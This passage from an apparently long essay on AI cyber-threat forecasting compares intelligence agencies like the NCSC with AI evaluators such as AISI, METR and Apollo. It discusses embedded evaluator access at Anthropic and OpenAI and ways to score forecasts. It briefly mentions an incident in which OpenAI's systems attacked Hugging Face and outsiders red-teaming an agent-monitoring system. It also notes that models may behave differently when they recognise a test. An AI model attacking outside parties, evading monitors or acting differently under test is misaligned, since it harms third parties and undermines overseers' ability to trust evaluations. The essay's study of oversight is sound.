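The NCSC's incident figures do not show a clear rise either. According to HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025*, the NCSC received 1,727 reports and dealt with 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, and incidents in its "highly significant" category rose by 50 per cent. The following year, reports rose by 6 per cent to 1,831, but incidents that needed its support fell by 21 per cent to 337. Changes in who asks for help could explain either movement.

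The count of "nationally significant" incidents, which appears to have fallen from 204 to 80, is even harder to interpret. In April 2026 Horne said the agency was still handling about four a week (Daily Maverick, 2026), and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'* quotes him as calling the number "fairly steady". At that rate, the total from September to April would already have passed 130. The agency has probably changed what it counts, so the figures are not good evidence of a fall or of anything else.

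The forecast could be right despite a delay. Attackers need time to turn a published fix into a working attack, and some exploitation goes unnoticed, which makes a forecast of more attacks look less accurate than it is. But the forecast could also be wrong, because when a vendor uses AI to find and fix a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it against anyone who installs the fix. A surge in discovered flaws could therefore come before a surge in attacks or help prevent one.

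The American reports and Friedman's survey suggest that security officials tend to expect more events than happen. If the NCSC's analysts do the same, their forecasts of growing harm should be read with more caution than their forecasts about technology.

### How other forecasters did

Most people who forecast AI progress over the same period also underestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts for the previous 18 months, a period that began shortly before the NCSC's second assessment. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

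Compared with these other forecasts, the 30 per cent chance given to full automation was an ordinary error, if it was an error. The NCSC's analysts also deserve some credit for writing that "technical surprise is likely". But they did not say whether AI would progress faster or slower than expected, so a sudden stall would also have fit the warning.

All these forecasters were predicting the same technology over the same months, so one unexpectedly fast run of progress could have made them all wrong. Todd's review is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent forecasts would be. It does count against discounting AI companies' predictions because the companies have something to sell, since doing so would have made an analyst less accurate over this period.

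Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, while most of the NCSC's judgements are about attackers and victims. His review gives analysts much more reason to raise their forecasts of what models will be able to do than their forecasts of damage, because the expected rise in exploitation had not appeared by November 2026.

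## How intelligence analysts and AI evaluators could correct each other

A forecast of AI-powered attacks needs evidence about both models and attackers, and no organisation has enough of both. Testers such as AISI and METR know what the models can do. Agencies such as the NCSC know more about who wants to attack whom, and how well the targets defend themselves. The case for bringing them together rests on three claims:

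1. The two communities err in different directions.
2. Each has evidence that the other lacks.
3. Exchanging it would make both more accurate without making either less independent.

### Whether exchange would reduce error

The first claim is only partly true. Intelligence analysts and AI evaluators have both underestimated the models. The NCSC's analysts thought full automation unlikely by 2027, and AISI expected its hardest range to challenge models for much longer than it did. Both groups can also lead readers to overestimate the damage. Security officials tend to expect more events than happen, and a test without active defenders makes an attack look easier than it would be. Whether the groups underestimate or overestimate seems to depend more on the question than on which group answers it.

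Sharing results can still help if the two groups make the same mistake for different reasons. Suppose the NCSC's forecast was too low because its analysts hadn't seen the latest models, and AISI's was too low because it misjudged how fast models would improve. AISI's results would then correct the NCSC's mistake, but not AISI's own.

The second claim has better support. Agencies hold most of the evidence about attackers' habits and victims' defences, and testers have evidence that no intercept would contain, such as a model's written reasoning during an attack. But neither sees all of the AI companies' records of misuse.

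Nobody appears to have measured whether exchange between intelligence analysts and AI evaluators makes forecasts about AI threats more accurate. The closest evidence comes from outsiders who have examined a company's systems. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers can check whether a vulnerability is real, so this is good evidence that outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss.

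Judgements are harder to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report and a great deal of other internal data. Readers could learn from the disagreement that the question was closer than Anthropic's verdict suggested, but they couldn't tell from it which of the two was right.

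### Channels between testers and agencies

In Britain the two communities already work together. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Startups Magazine reported that the institute's new focus would build on the NCSC's expertise, and that a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. AISI has since shared work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI. The NCSC advised on AISI's harder cyber ranges, and experts from both bodies are joining MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre.

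The public accounts of these arrangements don't reveal whether AISI's testers read secret reports about attackers, or whether the NCSC's analysts see test results that AISI withholds from everyone else.

AISI also partners with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, which the institute considers a security risk in itself. If that is right, AISI could end up testing models that another part of government wants to buy.

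Less is known about the American ties. In 2024 the institute that later became CAISI set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the National Security Agency and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it told CAISI to work with the intelligence agencies on evaluations. Little is public about their dealings since then.

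Testers share more openly with one another. The AI Security Institute has described how it and CAISI looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, using details that the companies don't publish. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would exchange findings on what frontier models can do, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Such agreements let testers compare methods and results but don't give them intelligence agencies' evidence about attackers.

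### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. It cites an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee.

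Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six people from METR would have this access and that Anthropic could not veto their reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to study that material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions.

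Three weeks later, METR published an assessment based on high-level access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it redacted so much of their evidence to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

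A company's right to veto a report is a poor guide to how much the company removes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had much less confidential information to reveal.

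OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing material |
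| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Confidential evidence, and anything learned from employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

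Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits as essential to the deal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the September promise. He also thought that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, was doing something close to contract work.

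Transluce similarly says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

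The most serious restriction for an intelligence analyst is that Transluce can't publish its results on unreleased models, which are the best available guide to what attackers may be able to use in a year's time. Transluce will give its complete report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms don't provide for giving a copy to any government. An official with the right clearance could read the full report in confidence, which would improve forecasts without revealing anything to OpenAI's rivals.

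### What agencies could take from evaluators

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks most of AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she calls for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Intelligence agencies can't publish that much, but they could copy several of the evaluators' habits.

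The easiest practice for agencies to adopt is the redaction statement, in which METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The NCSC could add a line to each judgement, such as "This depends mainly on evidence we have left out". Readers could then tell judgements supported by secret evidence from those based on public sources and general reasoning. The agency might need to omit the line when even the existence of a source is secret.

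AISI also published its test conditions, so outsiders know about the faulty router and the missing defenders in its hardest range. A forecast's assumptions are the equivalent of those conditions. ODNI already tells American analysts to state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and to explain what follows if it is wrong. The linchpin of the NCSC's judgement on automated attacks was presumably an assumption about the rate of AI progress.

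EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important alongside access to a company. Repeatable results are harder for an intelligence agency to produce, since nobody can rerun an intercept. An agency could get part of the benefit by giving the same file to two teams that don't confer, then publishing how far apart their probability estimates were.

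That gap would also indicate how uncertain the estimate is. METR's work at Anthropic provides a fuller example of reporting uncertainty. On Anthropic's index of model capabilities, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An NCSC analyst could similarly write "about 30 per cent, with colleagues' estimates ranging from 15 to 50", which would show readers how far the analysts disagree, as "unlikely" does not.

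Agencies could also update their assessments more often. The NCSC left 16 months between its first and second assessments of AI and 18 between the second and third. At the rate METR measured, models' time horizons grow about 32-fold in 18 months. The agency could change one probability and explain why, without rewriting the whole document. Weekly changes would make the forecast hard to plan around, so once a quarter is probably often enough.

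### What evaluators could take from agencies

Testers most need evidence of the methods real attackers use. The NCSC knows from incidents how intruders get in, and could describe typical weaknesses and response times without naming victims. AISI could start its test attacks from the four routes behind most incidents in large organisations, and add defenders who react as quickly as a typical security team. The results would be a much better guide to the danger British companies face.

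Evaluators could also set out rival explanations more systematically. METR did this when it found that progress had sped up by only 1.4 times across all developers' models, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. American analysts are also supposed to identify indicators that would make one explanation more likely than another. For METR, one such indicator might be how models perform on new, private tasks that no developer could have tuned them for.

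AI evaluators could prevent some misreadings of test results by stating likelihood and confidence separately. After GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, AISI might have stated with high confidence that the model would very likely succeed again on the same network. It might also have judged the model likely to succeed against a typical hardened company, but with low confidence because it had tested only one network.

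Intelligence officers also routinely ask whether a source is misleading them. ODNI's standards list "denial and deception", meaning hidden or planted information, among the factors that affect a source's credibility. AI evaluators can be misled by a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or by a company that shows them an unrepresentative selection of records, perhaps without meaning to.

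The usual defence is to compare the source with something it doesn't control. Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use, and they can choose the logs at random. If one record in a hundred shows a problem, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such record:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A sample chosen by the company offers no such guarantee, however large it is.

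### "Unlikely to 2027" as a forecast that can be scored

In this version, the NCSC's judgement on fully automated attacks is a May 2025 forecast about real attacks. "Unlikely" still means 30 per cent, and the 12 per cent is an illustration.

| Element | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" | A hostile group's AI system breaks into an organisation that meets the Cyber Assessment Framework, then steals data or disrupts services. Nobody directs or approves a step after naming the target |
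| Date | "To 2027" | The attack happens by 31 December 2027, and confirmation comes by 30 June 2028 |
| Who decides | Not stated | The NCSC or AISI, in a published finding based on the attacker's logs |
| Probability | "Unlikely" | 30 per cent that it happens; 12 per cent that it happens and is confirmed |
| Confidence | Not stated | Low, because AI is changing fast and few investigators can see which steps a model carried out |
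| What would raise it | Not stated | A model breaks into a hardened range unaided; an open-weight model does the same; AI companies' logs show attackers approving fewer steps |
| What would lower it | Not stated | Improved models keep failing against active defenders |

The forecast needs two probabilities, one for an automated attack and one for a confirmed automated attack, because investigators would miss some. If the chance of an attack is 30 per cent and investigators would confirm 40 per cent of attacks in time, the chance of a confirmed attack is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 per cent. Only the second probability can be scored. On the yardstick it is "highly unlikely", so an agency that published it alone would make the danger look smaller than its analysts believed.

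Analysts can also decide in advance how far an indicator should move them. Suppose they thought that a model had an 80 per cent chance of beating a hardened range by the end of 2026 if a real automated attack was going to happen by the end of 2027, and a 40 per cent chance if it wasn't. After AISI's result of December 2026, the probability of a real attack would be

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.46

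That moves the judgement from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility", and the chance of a confirmed attack would rise from 12 to about 18 per cent. An analyst who disagreed could challenge the 80 or the 40, which is more productive than arguing about the word "unlikely".

The agency should have published a separate forecast about the technology. It could have given the probability that, by 31 December 2026, a model would break into a hardened simulated network without human help in at least half of ten or more runs. AISI's test would have settled that question, even if the question about attackers remained unanswered.

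### Objections to closer ties

Secrecy is the obvious obstacle. An agency would be right not to send its intercepts to a small research group, because such groups are tempting targets for spies and thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key it used for paid access to public AI models in March, and that others probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

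An evaluator who sees secret evidence might also need an agency's permission to publish, and the agency could refuse. Most of the remedies avoid this problem because they require only general descriptions of how attackers behave. Where testers do need secrets, AISI could separate the staff who read them from those who write its public reports.

Dependence on companies is harder to avoid. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it still depends on them for access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. An evaluator who expects to ask for access again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic shows that an evaluator can resist this pressure, though readers can't see the criticisms that evaluators decide to withhold. Cotra argues that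 published evidence helps here too, because it lets outsiders recognise an evaluator who is too friendly to a company, but redactions weaken that check where it matters most.

An agency that learns about models from the same companies has the same problem. Open-weight models partly solve it, because anyone can test them without permission, as CAISI has done with Chinese ones. But they lag behind the frontier, so testing them can't replace access to unreleased models.

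Closer ties could also leave both communities with the same mistakes. Suppose an agency and an evaluator each estimate a probability, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The typical error of their average is

10 × √((1 + r) / 2)

where r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the typical error falls to about 7 points. If both have read the same company report and r is 0.8, it falls only to about 9.5. Two estimates then look like independent support for each other when they are closer to one estimate counted twice, much as in circular reporting.

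The former analyst who wrote in The Cipher Brief suggested another way to get a second opinion: give an AI model the same reporting as the analyst and compare their probabilities. The comparison could start a useful argument, but the model would have the same gaps in its evidence, and it would be awkward to rely on an AI model to judge the dangers of AI.

A better safeguard is for each side to write down its probability estimate before they exchange evidence, and to publish both the first and the revised figures. Readers who saw a large gap between the first figures would know that the evidence supports more than one view. MI5's wish for "a single version of the truth" conflicts with this approach, so its new centre should at least keep a record of its experts' first estimates.

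Public forecasts might also help adversaries. A probability is of little use to a ransomware gang, but a list of indicators could reveal what an agency can see. The agency could withhold the sensitive part and publish only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text. When the agency released the text years later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had changed the wording. The text should include a long random string so that outsiders can't work out the wording by testing guesses against the code.

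Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose an agency publishes ten warnings, each of an attack with a 30 per cent chance of happening, and organisations respond by halving the risk. On average, 1.5 of the attacks will happen instead of three, and the agency will seem to have exaggerated because organisations acted on its warnings. It could avoid this by publishing two probabilities, one if defences stay as they are and one if organisations follow the advice, along with a measure of which condition was met, such as the share of exposed systems that receive a fix within a week. Its analysts would then be scored on the probability for that condition.
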